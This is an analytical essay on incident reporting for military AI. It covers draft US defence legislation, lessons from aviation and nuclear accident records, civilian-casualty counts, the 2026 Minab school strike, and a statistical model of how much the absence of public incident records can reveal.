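A separate Senate bill, S. 4656, has its own definition of a "covered incident". According to the bill text on GovInfo, the definition concerns contractors that supply the Pentagon with frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI. It probably wouldn't cover a company that makes a small classifier for a drone.

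The House passed its defence bill by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, with an AI reporting programme still in it, MeriTalk reported. In early December there was still no final act. Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle the defence bill and the defence budget at the same time, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*, and Common Dreams reported that party leaders were considering merging the bill with a government funding bill. Negotiators could adopt either reporting system, combine the two or drop both.

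### A near miss, from one unit to another

Suppose the House draft became law. An Army drone's camera picks up an allied recovery vehicle, an armoured truck with a crane, used to tow broken-down tanks. The crane looks a little like a gun barrel, so the classifier labels the vehicle as a tank and the drone locks on. The operator recognises the vehicle and cancels the attack. Another company has built the same classifier into the gunsight of a ground robot that the Marines use in another country. The Marines will benefit from the near miss only if seven things happen.

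1. The operator has to recognise it as a near miss. Cancelling bad suggestions is part of his job, and if he cancels several a day, this one may seem routine.
2. He has to report it. He may be at the end of a long shift, with the reporting form on a classified network in another building, and he may worry that someone will ask why he let the drone get so far.
3. Somebody has to save the camera images, the classifier's label and the version number of the software. If the drone records over its memory after 48 hours, a report on the third day will have no data behind it.
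4. An analyst has to establish whether the classifier contributed.
5. The official in charge has to put the report in the right category. The draft has three, for events that need a local response, a response from the programme or a response from the whole department. One cancelled attack by one drone could easily look local.
6. The official has to find out who else uses the classifier. The Marines' supplier may sell it under another name, or the robot may belong to a special access programme that hasn't admitted the official.
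7. The Marines have to install a corrected version and test it, or restrict the robot until they can. A fix that works for a drone looking down may not work for a robot at ground level.

If each of the seven steps independently succeeded nine times in ten, the Marines would get a fix after only 48 per cent of such near misses (0.9 to the power 7). Some steps would probably succeed much less often. The first two depend on one tired person, and the sixth depends on a list of the models each system uses, which the draft doesn't require.

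The draft's effect depends mostly on the fifth step. For a department-wide matter, the official must require a written correction plan, and confirmation that any fixes in it are in place, before the system continues in use. For a programme-level matter, the official coordinates whatever response seems appropriate. The draft prescribes nothing for a local matter. A wrong category could therefore leave the Marines' robot in use with the fault, even if the operator had done everything right.

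The analyst would start by running the saved images through the same version of the classifier to find out what the AI contributed. If it labels the vehicle a tank again, she could change one thing at a time. Suppose it mislabels 3 of 100 pictures of recovery vehicles with the crane lowered, and 58 of 100 with the crane raised. She can then be fairly sure that the crane matters, without knowing how the network reached its answer. If the classifier labels the saved images correctly, she has to check for other causes. For example, the drone might have used an out-of-date map of friendly positions, or the operator might have selected the wrong vehicle. There may also have been several causes, as in the Patriot shootings, so she should ask whether the AI contributed, not whether it was the sole cause.

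She needs the supplier's cooperation or a copy of the model to do this. The draft calls for a mechanism for timely access to logs, system data and model information. It doesn't explain what happens if an existing contract lets the supplier refuse.

She also needs the evidence quickly, and "prompt" is a weak deadline. California law, by contrast, gives the largest AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A military system would probably need separate deadlines, perhaps a few hours to save the data, two days for a first report and a month for the analysis. If the analysis took much longer, it might describe a version that the unit no longer used, because Hegseth has demanded that new models be deployable within 30 days of release.

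### How the military counts aircraft accidents

American forces sort accidents, which they call mishaps, into classes by their consequences. The Pentagon's thresholds of October 2019 are as follows.

| Class | Cost of damage | Or harm to people |
|---|---|---|
| A | $2.5 million or more, or a destroyed aircraft | A death or permanent total disability |
| B | $600,000 to $2.5 million | A permanent partial disability, or three or more people in hospital |
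| C | $60,000 to $600,000 | An injury or illness that costs a day or more of work |
| D | $25,000 to $60,000 | A lesser injury that still needs recording |

An accident's class determines how thoroughly the service investigates it. Each service has a safety centre that collects reports, and commanders must report the worst accidents within hours. The centres also accept reports of hazards and near misses that fall below the accident thresholds.

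The services publish accident rates as well as totals. In the 2024 fiscal year, the Army had 15 Class A flight accidents, or 1.9 for every 100,000 hours flown. The rate matters because a fleet that flies twice as much will usually have more crashes even if it is just as safe. Rates also let outsiders spot a trend without learning anything useful to an enemy. The rate of serious accidents rose by 55 per cent in four years, according to figures that the Pentagon gave Congress and Senator Elizabeth Warren released in 2025.

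After a serious crash the service normally runs two investigations. A safety board tries to work out how to prevent another crash, and it can promise witnesses that nobody will use their statements to punish them. A separate legal investigation collects evidence for disciplinary action, compensation claims and the public. The safety board gives the legal investigation factual material, such as flight data, photographs and maintenance records, but withholds the confidential statements and its own conclusions. The Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that the Freedom of Information Act doesn't require the release of such statements.

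The public can still learn a lot from the legal investigation. In November 2023, an Air Force Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors, crashed off Japan and killed all eight people aboard. Eight months later, the Air Force published a report blaming a failed gearbox and the crew's decision to keep flying despite repeated warnings. The findings embarrassed both the aircraft's makers and the Air Force. Military AI has no comparable process for investigating failures and publishing the findings.

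### What confidential testimony costs the public

Confidentiality makes it much harder for anyone outside the safety board to find out whether a programme sidelined a concern. Suppose a drone with the faulty classifier crashes in dust, and an engineer tells the board that the programme manager cancelled the dust flights to meet a delivery date. The board can recommend new flights, but the service can't use the statement to discipline the manager, and the public won't see it. The legal investigators can interview the engineer, but they can't promise him confidentiality, so he may say less, and they may not know to ask about the flights. The board could establish privately that the programme had sidelined a concern, while the public report described only a classifier that failed in dust.

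The argument for confidentiality is that without it, the engineer might have told nobody, and the next drone would have crashed too. This argument is strong while other drones with the same fault are still flying, but it is a much weaker reason to keep documents secret. The test schedule, deficiency report, waiver and hazard log all existed before the crash, and officials will keep writing such documents whether or not investigators can later publish them. A sensible rule would protect what witnesses say but give legal investigators every existing document, so that they could find the open deficiency report without the engineer's help.

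The House draft would give witnesses less protection than aviation reporting does. It emphasises "non-punitive reporting" and bars the department from retaliating against someone who reports in good faith "on the basis of that report alone". An operator who reported a near miss and admitted ignoring a warning might still be disciplined for ignoring it. The ban applies only to the department, so an engineer fired by her own company would probably have to rely on the contractor whistleblower law.

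The reporting programme also offers the public less, because it requires no separate investigation with a public report. If an AI system killed an allied crew, other rules might still lead to such an investigation, but the programme itself could operate entirely out of public view.

### Where software differs from aircraft

The mishap classes depend largely on injuries and the cost of damage to equipment. A classifier that mislabels 50 lorries may cost the government nothing. A small drone counts by its price, so losing one worth $40,000 would be only a Class D accident. The accident figures also leave out damage by the enemy, and an attack on the wrong target usually goes to investigators of friendly fire or civilian harm. A scale for AI would have to grade incidents by the harm they could have caused. By that measure, the lock on the recovery vehicle was a potential Class A accident, although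 nothing was damaged and nobody was hurt.

Flight hours don't suit every system either. They would work reasonably well for a drone, but a targeting tool on a server might need a rate per 1,000 recommendations, and a chatbot a rate per 1,000 tasks. A single figure combining these rates would be meaningless. A new version also complicates the count, since the old version's hours are weak evidence of how the new one will perform.

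The biggest difference is that many systems can share one model. When the Air Force finds a cracked part in one type of aircraft, it knows which aircraft have that part and can ground them. A language model might be summarising intercepted messages for one command, planning deliveries for another and writing code for a third. Switching it off everywhere because of a fault in the summaries could do more harm than the fault. But if each user is to decide whether to switch it off, all of them need to know about the fault, including those in secret programmes.

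Computer security offers a better model for this part of the system. When a researcher finds a flaw in widely used software, the flaw gets a public identification number and a list of affected versions, so users can check whether they have one of them. The Pentagon could do the same on its classified networks if each programme kept a list of its models and versions. Users could then be warned about the crane without learning which unit had the near miss or what the drone was doing there.

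Test results would need similar treatment. The Marines would save time if they could reuse the analyst's 200 pictures of recovery vehicles. The House draft's "repository" for test and evaluation would be a directory of test facilities and wouldn't hold test data.

### What public databases collect

Outsiders already have two large collections of AI failures. Anyone can send the AI Incident Database a link to a published report of an AI system causing harm or nearly doing so. Its editors check the submission and group reports of the same event. The OECD's monitor uses software to search news articles for AI failures, group articles about the same event and classify each event.

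Both databases start from published accounts, so they mostly cover military failures that a journalist has already discovered and connected to AI. No article will describe the near miss with the recovery vehicle. Even when a missile hits the wrong building, reporters may establish that within a day but never learn that software recommended the building. The articles will then describe an air strike, and neither database is likely to list it as an AI incident.

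The databases are still useful to military developers, which is presumably why the Pentagon's toolkit linked to one. A fault that makes a civilian car mistake a lorry for open sky may also affect a drone. But the Pentagon's own failures seldom reach the database, so information flows mostly from civilian developers to military ones.

### Compulsory or voluntary reports

Two civilian proposals differ on whether reporting should be compulsory. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require certain AI developers to report to the Secretary of Commerce. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* would instead have the National Institute of Standards and Technology run a programme to support voluntary reports of AI flaws.

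A legal duty to report incidents works best when somebody can check whether people obey it. A unit that loses a drone has to explain where it went, and a death leads to an inquiry. But if only the operator knows about a near miss, the duty is almost impossible to enforce. Punishing late reports might even make things worse, because an operator who had missed the deadline would be safest saying nothing.

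Civil aviation collects incident reports through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, receives the reports and removes the names. A pilot who accidentally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days usually avoids a penalty. The reports can't reliably show how often incidents happen, since nobody knows how many pilots don't report them, but they have revealed hazards before any crash did.

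The best arrangement for military AI is probably a duty to report harm combined with a confidential channel for near misses. The House draft includes a duty and a protected channel, but makes the same department official responsible for everything. Operators might be more candid with a body outside their chain of command, as pilots are with NASA.

Automatic records would also help, because they don't depend on anyone having the courage to report a problem. Every drone could store the images and labels whenever an operator cancels an attack. If 500 drones each had ten cancellations a day, this would produce 5,000 records a day, far too many for people to read. Software could pick out cases where the target was close to a known friendly position, and analysts could check a random sample of the rest. Operators would probably accept this more readily if commanders couldn't use the records to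 rank them.

### What to publish

Publishing the reports in full would help outsiders most. Researchers could look for patterns that the Pentagon missed, and allies would learn that their recovery vehicles were in danger. But an enemy would also learn that a raised crane makes the classifier label a recovery vehicle as a tank, and could build decoys before the Marines installed the fix. Operators might also write less if they expected newspapers to quote them.

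Totals avoid most of these problems but are easier to manipulate. An official who wanted the year's figures to look better could put more events in the local category, and readers who saw only the totals couldn't tell. The GAO or the inspector general would need to check a sample of the files. A programme that encouraged near-miss reports might also look more dangerous than one that discouraged them, so officials would need to publish separate totals for harmful incidents and near misses.

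The number of unresolved reports would be the most useful total for detecting sidelined concerns. For example, the Pentagon might announce that 40 faults needed a department-wide response last year, that it fixed 28, and that authorised officials accepted the risk of 7. Congress could then ask whether the systems with the 5 unresolved faults were still in use. The House draft would give the defence committees the number of reports and a summary of corrective actions, but it doesn't require the number of reports still open or the number of risks officials accepted.

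The Pentagon could publish individual reports later, releasing an edited account of a near miss once every user had installed the fix or the system had left service. When an AI system kills somebody, there is a good case for publishing sooner, as the Air Force did with the Osprey, because the victim's family has a stronger claim to an explanation than a researcher looking for patterns.

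## What an absence of public incident records can show

Suppose the Army has flown the drone with the vehicle classifier for two years, and no public record describes an incident in which the classifier contributed to harm. The manufacturer might cite this as evidence that the drone is safe, while a critic might cite it as evidence of a cover-up. How much the absence of records supports either claim depends mainly on how likely the public would have been to hear about an incident if there had been one.

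### From an incident to a public record

This likelihood is the disclosure probability, *d*. An incident enters a public record as an AI incident only if four things happen.

1. Somebody notices the harm. If the drone destroys a lorry on an empty road at night, the Army may never learn that it wasn't a tank.
2. Somebody works out that AI contributed. An investigator may establish that the lorry was civilian and stop there, blaming the operator.
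3. Somebody records this where others can find it. A remark in a unit's daily log probably won't do.
4. The record becomes public, whether through an official release, a leak or a court case.

*d* is the product of the four steps' chances of success, each given that the earlier steps have succeeded. If the chances are 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, then *d* is 0.05, and the public hears of one incident in 20. Nobody has measured these chances for military AI, and the figures only illustrate how quickly multiplying chances shrinks *d*.

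Secrecy mostly affects the fourth step. It can also lower the other three chances, for instance when the analyst who would recognise the fault isn't cleared to see the images. But if the Pentagon published every record it had and the first three chances stayed the same, *d* would rise only to 0.2, so the public would still miss four out of five incidents even though nobody had hidden them.

### How many incidents silence can rule out

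Let *M* be the expected number of incidents in a programme over some period, given how dangerous the system is and how much troops use it. If incidents happen independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. If each incident also has the same independent chance *d* of becoming public, the number of public records follows a Poisson distribution with an average of *Md*. The chance of no public record is then *e*^(−*Md*), where *e* is about 2.718.

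For example, if a programme is likely to have about 20 incidents and *d* is 0.05, the expected number of public records is one. The chance of there being none is exp(−1), or 37 per cent, so an outsider shouldn't be surprised to find nothing.

The formula can also be used to set an upper limit on *M*. A common standard is to rule out any value of *M* that would have produced no public records less than 5 per cent of the time. Since exp(−3) is almost exactly 0.05, an absence of records rules out any *M* above about 3 divided by *d*. That limit is about three expected incidents if every incident becomes public, and about 60 if *d* is 0.05.

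| Disclosure probability | Silence rules out more than | Chance of silence if a programme expects 10 incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 expected incidents | 0.005% |
| 0.9 | 3.3 | 0.01% |
| 0.3 | 10 | 5% |
| 0.2 | 15 | 14% |
| 0.05 | 60 | 61% |
| 0.01 | 300 | 90% |

A limit of 60 doesn't mean that 60 incidents probably happened. A programme with no incidents at all would look exactly the same.

The limit is also too strict because the model's assumptions tend to make silence look more informative than it is. For example, incidents caused by software often come in groups. Suppose a programme expects 60 incidents from six faulty updates that cause ten each, and each group either becomes public as a whole or stays hidden as a whole. With a *d* of 0.05, the chance of silence is exp(−0.3), or 74 per cent, whereas the simple model gives 5 per cent.

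Outsiders are also unsure about *d*. If it is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.09, the average is still 0.05, but an absence of public records rules out only expected incident counts above about 230, because *d* is more likely to be the lower value when no records appear. Disclosure also takes time. If half of the records that ever become public take more than a year to appear, a *d* of 0.05 falls to 0.025 for a year that has just ended, and the limit doubles from 60 to 120.

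### A safer programme or a more secretive one

A buyer, an ally or a committee of Congress may care more about which of two programmes is safer than about the number of incidents. If the safer programme averages one incident a year, the riskier one averages ten, and both have a *d* of 0.05, the chance of a year with no public incident records is 95 per cent for the safer programme and 61 per cent for the riskier one. Such a year is therefore only 1.6 times as likely for the safer programme. Someone who initially thought a programme equally likely to be either one would, after a year without public records, put the chance that it was the safer one at 61 per cent, only slightly above the 50 per cent they started with.

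With a *d* of 0.9, the safer programme would have a year with no public incident records 41 per cent of the time, and the riskier one about once in 8,000 years. Such a year would therefore be about 3,300 times as likely for the safer programme as for the riskier one.

Both calculations use the same *d* for the two programmes, but the riskier one may well be more secretive. If *d* is 0.3 for the safer programme and 0.03 for the riskier one, each would average 0.3 public records a year. Each would then have a 74 per cent chance of a year with no public records, so such a year would not help tell them apart. If the riskier programme's *d* were 0.01, a year with no records would be 1.2 times as likely for the riskier programme as for the safer one, making it slight evidence of greater risk.

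There are good reasons to expect this pattern. A targeting tool in a special access programme can do much more harm than an office chatbot, and fewer people can complain about it. But a dangerous system can also attract attention. Repeated collisions by a boat are harder to conceal than a single one, and reporters who have found one failure tend to look for others.

A year with no public incident records is no better evidence for the critic who suspects a cover-up than for the manufacturer. A programme that publishes every incident but expects only 0.3 a year has a 74 per cent chance of such a year, the same as the risky programme with a *d* of 0.03. A critic who treated the lack of records as a sign of concealment would accuse both programmes. To show that officials concealed something, the critic needs evidence of what they did with a particular record, such as an order not to release it.

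### Nuclear accidents

Outsiders can't calculate *d* for military AI because they don't know the true number of incidents. For some older military failures, fuller records came out later and allow a rough check.

The Department of Defense's *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving U.S. Nuclear Weapons 1950-1980*, compiled in the winter of 1980–81, describes 32 accidents. It says that the list is believed to be complete, based on a review of all available records. But it warns that reporting rules varied between the services in the early years, so it was "possible but not likely" that an earlier accident had been missed.

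Eric Schlosser, an investigative journalist, later used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain a far longer, once-secret list. *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (Drollette, 2023) describes it as a 225-page Defense Department document with about 1,000 accidents and incidents from July 1957 to March 1967. Two leading safety engineers at Sandia, a national laboratory that worked on the weapons' safety, had never seen it until Schlosser showed it to them.

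Global Security Newswire's *Q&A* (2013) cites a report that Sandia ordered in 1970, which covered the period from 1950 to March 1968. It put the number of nuclear weapons that had been in an accident or a "significant" incident at 1,200 or more. This is a count of weapons, and one plane crash can involve several, so it isn't comparable with either of the other totals.

The share of nuclear accidents that the public learned of depends on how many of the 1,000 events on the longer list were serious. It can't be found by dividing 32 by 1,000, which gives 3 per cent, because only 21 of the 32 happened in the decade that the longer list covers, and the two lists count different things. To be on the official list, an event must have had a result such as an explosion or fire in a weapon, contamination, the loss of a weapon or a danger to the public. The longer list includes many lesser events, some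 of them trivial. If 50 of the 1,000 were serious enough to count as accidents, the official list included 42 per cent of them, and if 200 were, it included about 10 per cent.

People can reasonably disagree about which events were serious enough to count as accidents. In 1966 a nuclear warhead came off a Navy missile, fell about eight feet and was dented. The Pentagon included this in its first public list of accidents in 1968 and later downgraded it to a "significant incident". Schlosser points out that lightning striking a Jupiter missile wouldn't count as an accident under the Pentagon's definition, even though it might have led to a nuclear explosion and 16 of the 32 official accidents could not have.

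Some of the gaps have little to do with definitions. In January 1961 an American fighter carrying a hydrogen bomb dropped its fuel tanks on the runway at Lakenheath air base in England, and the burning fuel engulfed the bomb. The official definition includes the burning of a nuclear weapon, but the accident isn't on the list, and according to Schlosser the American and British governments both denied it happened. Maggelet and Oskins (2014) found that the list also omits four accidents in 1962 during launches of Thor missiles from Johnston Island in the Pacific. The Pentagon had told the press about at least two of these at the time, so an official list can leave out an accident that was never secret.

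The Pentagon's own lists allow a cleaner comparison, because the definition changes less. Maggelet and Oskins count 17 accidents on the 1968 list, its first public one, and the Pentagon later struck off at least two. So that list included at most 15 of the roughly 30 accidents that the Pentagon now dates to 1968 or earlier. By that measure, *d* was no more than about a half. These should have been easy cases compared with a classifier mislabelling a lorry, which leaves much less evidence. Most were plane crashes, fires or lost bombs, and their investigators knew that a nuclear weapon was present.

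Like the public, Sandia's safety officials didn't hear about many incidents. The Pentagon considered hundreds too minor to report to them, including one in which smoke poured from a missile's warhead after a short circuit. Schlosser says that crews rarely wrote down routine mistakes. So the chance of recording an incident was well below 1 even for the most closely guarded weapons in the arsenal, and the engineers who might have prevented the next incident sometimes knew little more than what newspapers had reported.

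### Air strikes in Iraq

The air war against Islamic State offers another check on official records, this time of civilian deaths. For *The Uncounted* (2017), an investigation in the New York Times Magazine, Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in northern Iraq, interviewed residents and studied satellite images. They also gave the American-led coalition the coordinates of all 103 strikes they had found in three areas. They concluded that about one coalition strike in five had killed civilians. The coalition had acknowledged civilian deaths in 89 of its more than 14,000 strikes in Iraq, or about one in 157.

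The survey's rate is 31 times the official one. If both had measured the same thing, the official count would have included about 3 per cent of the strikes that killed civilians. Chance can't explain a gap that large. If 20 strikes in a sample of 100 killed civilians, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 13 to 29 per cent, and even 13 per cent is 20 times the official rate.

But the two figures measure slightly different things. The survey covered places where people lived and worked, while the coalition's total includes strikes on remote positions, where a bomb is less likely to kill a civilian. The coalition could also count several bombs as one strike. It accepted that civilians had died only when it judged the evidence credible, and relied heavily on its own video and strike logs. Khan and Gopal relied more on people at the scene, who knew the victims but might have been mistaken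 about who was a fighter, or had reason to hide it. The real shortfall across the whole campaign may therefore have been smaller than a factor of 31, though these differences are unlikely to explain all of it.

Secrecy was only part of the reason deaths were missing from public records. Video from the air doesn't show who is inside a building, and the coalition seldom sent anyone to find out. Many deaths were probably never recorded, even in classified files.

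A count of AI incidents would miss more cases, because someone would also have to recognise AI's part in the strike. If an army acknowledged 3 per cent of the strikes that killed civilians, and its investigators recognised AI's contribution in half of the acknowledged strikes where it played a part, *d* would be about 0.016. An absence of public records would then rule out only an expected number of incidents above about 190. If the army acknowledged ten times as many of the strikes that killed civilians, that limit would fall to about 19.

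### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, American missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The strike could not have gone unnoticed, and Iran had strong reasons to publicise it.

The American role became public within two weeks, mostly through outsiders and leaks. On 7 March President Trump said that Iran was responsible. ProPublica reported that the next day Bellingcat, a group that investigates using public sources, said it had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school. The United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that a military inquiry had preliminarily found that the United States was responsible and that outdated targeting data may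 have led to the mistake. An official later told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit.

AI's role is still unsettled. Futurism reported that in March the inquiry was examining whether AI models or other data-processing software were to blame, though officials said the strike would come down to human error either way. A week after the preliminary finding, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign who blamed intelligence analysts for missing new walls and a separate entrance in satellite images, as well as public information about the school. The site was probably on a target list that people had compiled over many years. Albergotti argued that AI would have been less likely to make the analysts' mistake.

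In September Bloomberg gave a different emphasis, reporting that Pentagon investigators had found that faulty intelligence, old imagery and heavy reliance on AI all contributed to the attack. Some staff at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had expected the Maven Smart System to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir, which makes Maven, said it wasn't responsible for the underlying data or for identifying its deficiencies, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the attack, the company built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag what human reviewers may have missed.

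These accounts could all be true. Analysts may have left a school on a target list, and officers may have trusted software to catch an error it wasn't designed to catch. But researchers who agree on these facts could still count either zero or one AI incident in the opening attack, depending on their definition. If an incident requires an AI system to fail or behave in an unintended way, Minab may not count, because Maven may have done neither. If it is enough that people relied on AI too much, Minab is probably the deadliest military AI incident on record.

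To settle the matter, investigators would need to know what Maven displayed about the school, whether it had moved the site up the list, and what checks the staff would have made without it. The last is the hardest to establish, because American forces also made terrible targeting mistakes before they used these tools so widely. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, cites a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people and a 2021 strike that killed ten civilians. Officials also told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming assault had shortened the time available to finalise targets, which makes it hard to separate the effect of trusting the software from the effect of haste.

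The inquiry may have answered some of these questions. Its findings went to Central Command in April, but an official told CNN that further work was needed because the failures went back years, according to Egypt Independent. By October officials said the report had been all but complete for several months, and advisers to Hegseth intended to hold it until after the November elections at the earliest, as Bloomberg reported in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Publicly, the Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. There was no sign of a release by early December. The House's draft defence act would require the Pentagon to give the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of its completion, but the Pentagon would decide when it is complete.

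The harm at Minab was almost certain to be noticed and likely to be recorded internally. The public still can't say with confidence that it was an AI incident, because the Pentagon hasn't published the report containing the evidence about its cause. In cases like this, withholding a report also keeps outsiders from determining whether AI was responsible.

### Rates and comparisons between countries

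Even a complete count of incidents wouldn't show how dangerous a system is unless outsiders also knew how much troops had used it. American forces made 13,000 strikes in the first 38 days of the Iran campaign, according to Pentagon data cited by War on the Rocks. If nobody had reported an AI incident in any of those strikes, the limit with a *d* of 0.05 would be 60 expected incidents. That is about one for every 220 strikes if AI had helped choose all the targets. If AI had helped choose the targets for only a tenth of the strikes, the limit would be about one for every 22 of those, and the lack of reports would be much less reassuring.

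The magazine also reports that Central Command used Maven and Claude to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That is useful, but it doesn't show how many strikes went ahead mainly because the software had recommended them, or how many recommendations people rejected, and both figures are needed to calculate a rate.

Comparing countries by their public records can mislead, because countries differ in *d*, the chance that an incident becomes public, as well as in how much they use military AI. In an invented example, one country has 20 military AI incidents in a year and a *d* of 0.2, and another has 100 incidents and a *d* of 0.01. On average, the first would have four public records and the second would have one. The second country would look four times as safe despite having five times as many incidents, and there is a 37 per cent chance that it would have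 no public records at all.

The nuclear record has the same weakness. The official list covers only American weapons, and Schlosser says that nobody knows how many accidents have happened worldwide. He suspects that the Soviet Union had several serious ones, because its rate of industrial accidents was high. The inference is reasonable when a country has published nothing, but it is still a guess. Ranking countries by their published nuclear accidents would put the United States last for safety, largely because it released a list.

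Public databases of AI failures are also biased by how much work the people who run them do. The AI Incident Database lists its lead editor as the contributor of 902 new incidents, while anonymous contributors, the next largest source, account for 156. If the editor took a year off, the number of new incidents recorded would probably fall sharply, however often AI systems failed. The languages an editor reads presumably matter too, since a failure reported only in a local Russian newspaper is easy to miss.

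Entries can also reflect how much public debate a country has about AI. The OECD monitor classes its entry *Pentagon Pushes for Battlefield AI Amid Calls for Safeguards* as a hazard, although nothing had gone wrong. Public debate about the risks among generals and companies can therefore produce entries for a country that has had no failures, while a country that forbids such debate gets none of these entries.

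### Warnings that leave no trace in a count

Incident counts are even weaker evidence of whether anyone sidelined a concern. A programme that ignored ten warnings and avoided an accident by luck would look better than one that addressed every warning and then had an accident nobody foresaw.

The official list of American nuclear weapons accidents has no entries between the spring of 1968 and September 1980. Yet in 1974 Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice-president, warned in writing that seven types of air-delivered weapon had safety problems and that the government should retire or modify them. In a declassified history summarised by the National Security Archive (2022), William Stevens, a former Sandia safety official, described the response from the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission as "mostly delaying actions". Some defence officials were furious when Sandia's staff gave briefings with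 a board of burnt and crushed weapon parts.

One of the weapons that worried safety experts, a short-range missile carried by bombers, stayed on alert aircraft until 1990. Defense Secretary Richard Cheney then banned keeping it there in peacetime, after a senator took an interest, laboratory directors testified to Congress and the Washington Post exposed the problem. Stevens was a party to these arguments and had running conflicts with some of the officials he criticised, so his account may be unfair to them. Some may have judged the risk small and worth taking. But somebody who relied on the accident list would have seen 12 years without an accident and would not have known about the dispute.

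Three sources told CNN that before the Minab school strike, officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence for the sake of "expediency", although the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts about that intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. The Decoder describes a note, missed by the military, that identified the site as a school. Only the first account suggests that someone knowingly put speed ahead of the concern, but a database would record one strike in either case. It is also unclear how these alerts relate to the ones that staff reportedly expected from Maven. If the software did issue an alert and people ignored it, AI's part in the disaster would look rather different.

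Publicity about an incident doesn't settle such questions either. The day after the Minab strike, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a port in Kuwait. AI wasn't the issue, and the deaths were public knowledge. The surviving soldiers say that commanders had ignored warnings about how poorly the port was protected. The Army concluded in its report that "every effort was made" to prevent casualties, according to the Associated Press' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). The news agency obtained the report nine months after the attack, with more than 50 pages entirely blanked out. So *d* was close to 1 for the incident, but whether commanders heeded the warnings is still disputed.

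### When silence is informative

Outsiders can learn something from the absence of public incident records when an incident would have been hard to hide and troops have used the system a great deal. Deaths among a country's own soldiers, or an ally's, are the hardest to hide. Suppose *d* is 0.9 for an incident in which the drone attacks friendly troops and kills someone. With no public record of one after 100,000 flight hours, outsiders can rule out a rate above about one per 30,000 hours. After only 1,000 hours, they could rule out only rates above about one per 300 hours, and a rate just below that would still be alarming.

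The value of 0.9 holds only if investigators publish the cause as well as the death. An announcement that a soldier died in an accident, with no mention of software, wouldn't meet that condition. The conclusion applies only to friendly troops. A fleet that reliably spares soldiers could still have a poor record with lorry drivers, for whom *d* might be 0.02.

An absence of recorded incidents is also stronger evidence after a thorough search. If investigators with access to strike logs visit 200 places the drone attacked, talk to residents and find no mistaken targets, they can rule out an error rate above about 1.5 per cent at places like those. A reader who searches newspapers for the same 200 strikes and finds nothing learns far less, because the newspapers may never have sent a reporter.

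When two groups search independently, comparing their lists gives a rough estimate of how many incidents both missed. Suppose reporters find 20 incidents, a UN mission finds 15, and five are on both lists. The mission found a quarter of the reporters' incidents. If it also found a quarter of all incidents, there were about 60, of which about 30 are on neither list. The true total is probably higher, because both groups tend to find the same conspicuous cases.

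An absence of reports can be most informative when it begins suddenly. If units have been filing about 40 near-miss reports a year about a drone and then file none for a year, chance is a very unlikely explanation, with a Poisson probability of less than one in 10^17. Engineers may have fixed the fault, or the drones may be in storage. If neither is true, operators have probably stopped reporting, which should worry their commander more than the 40 reports did.
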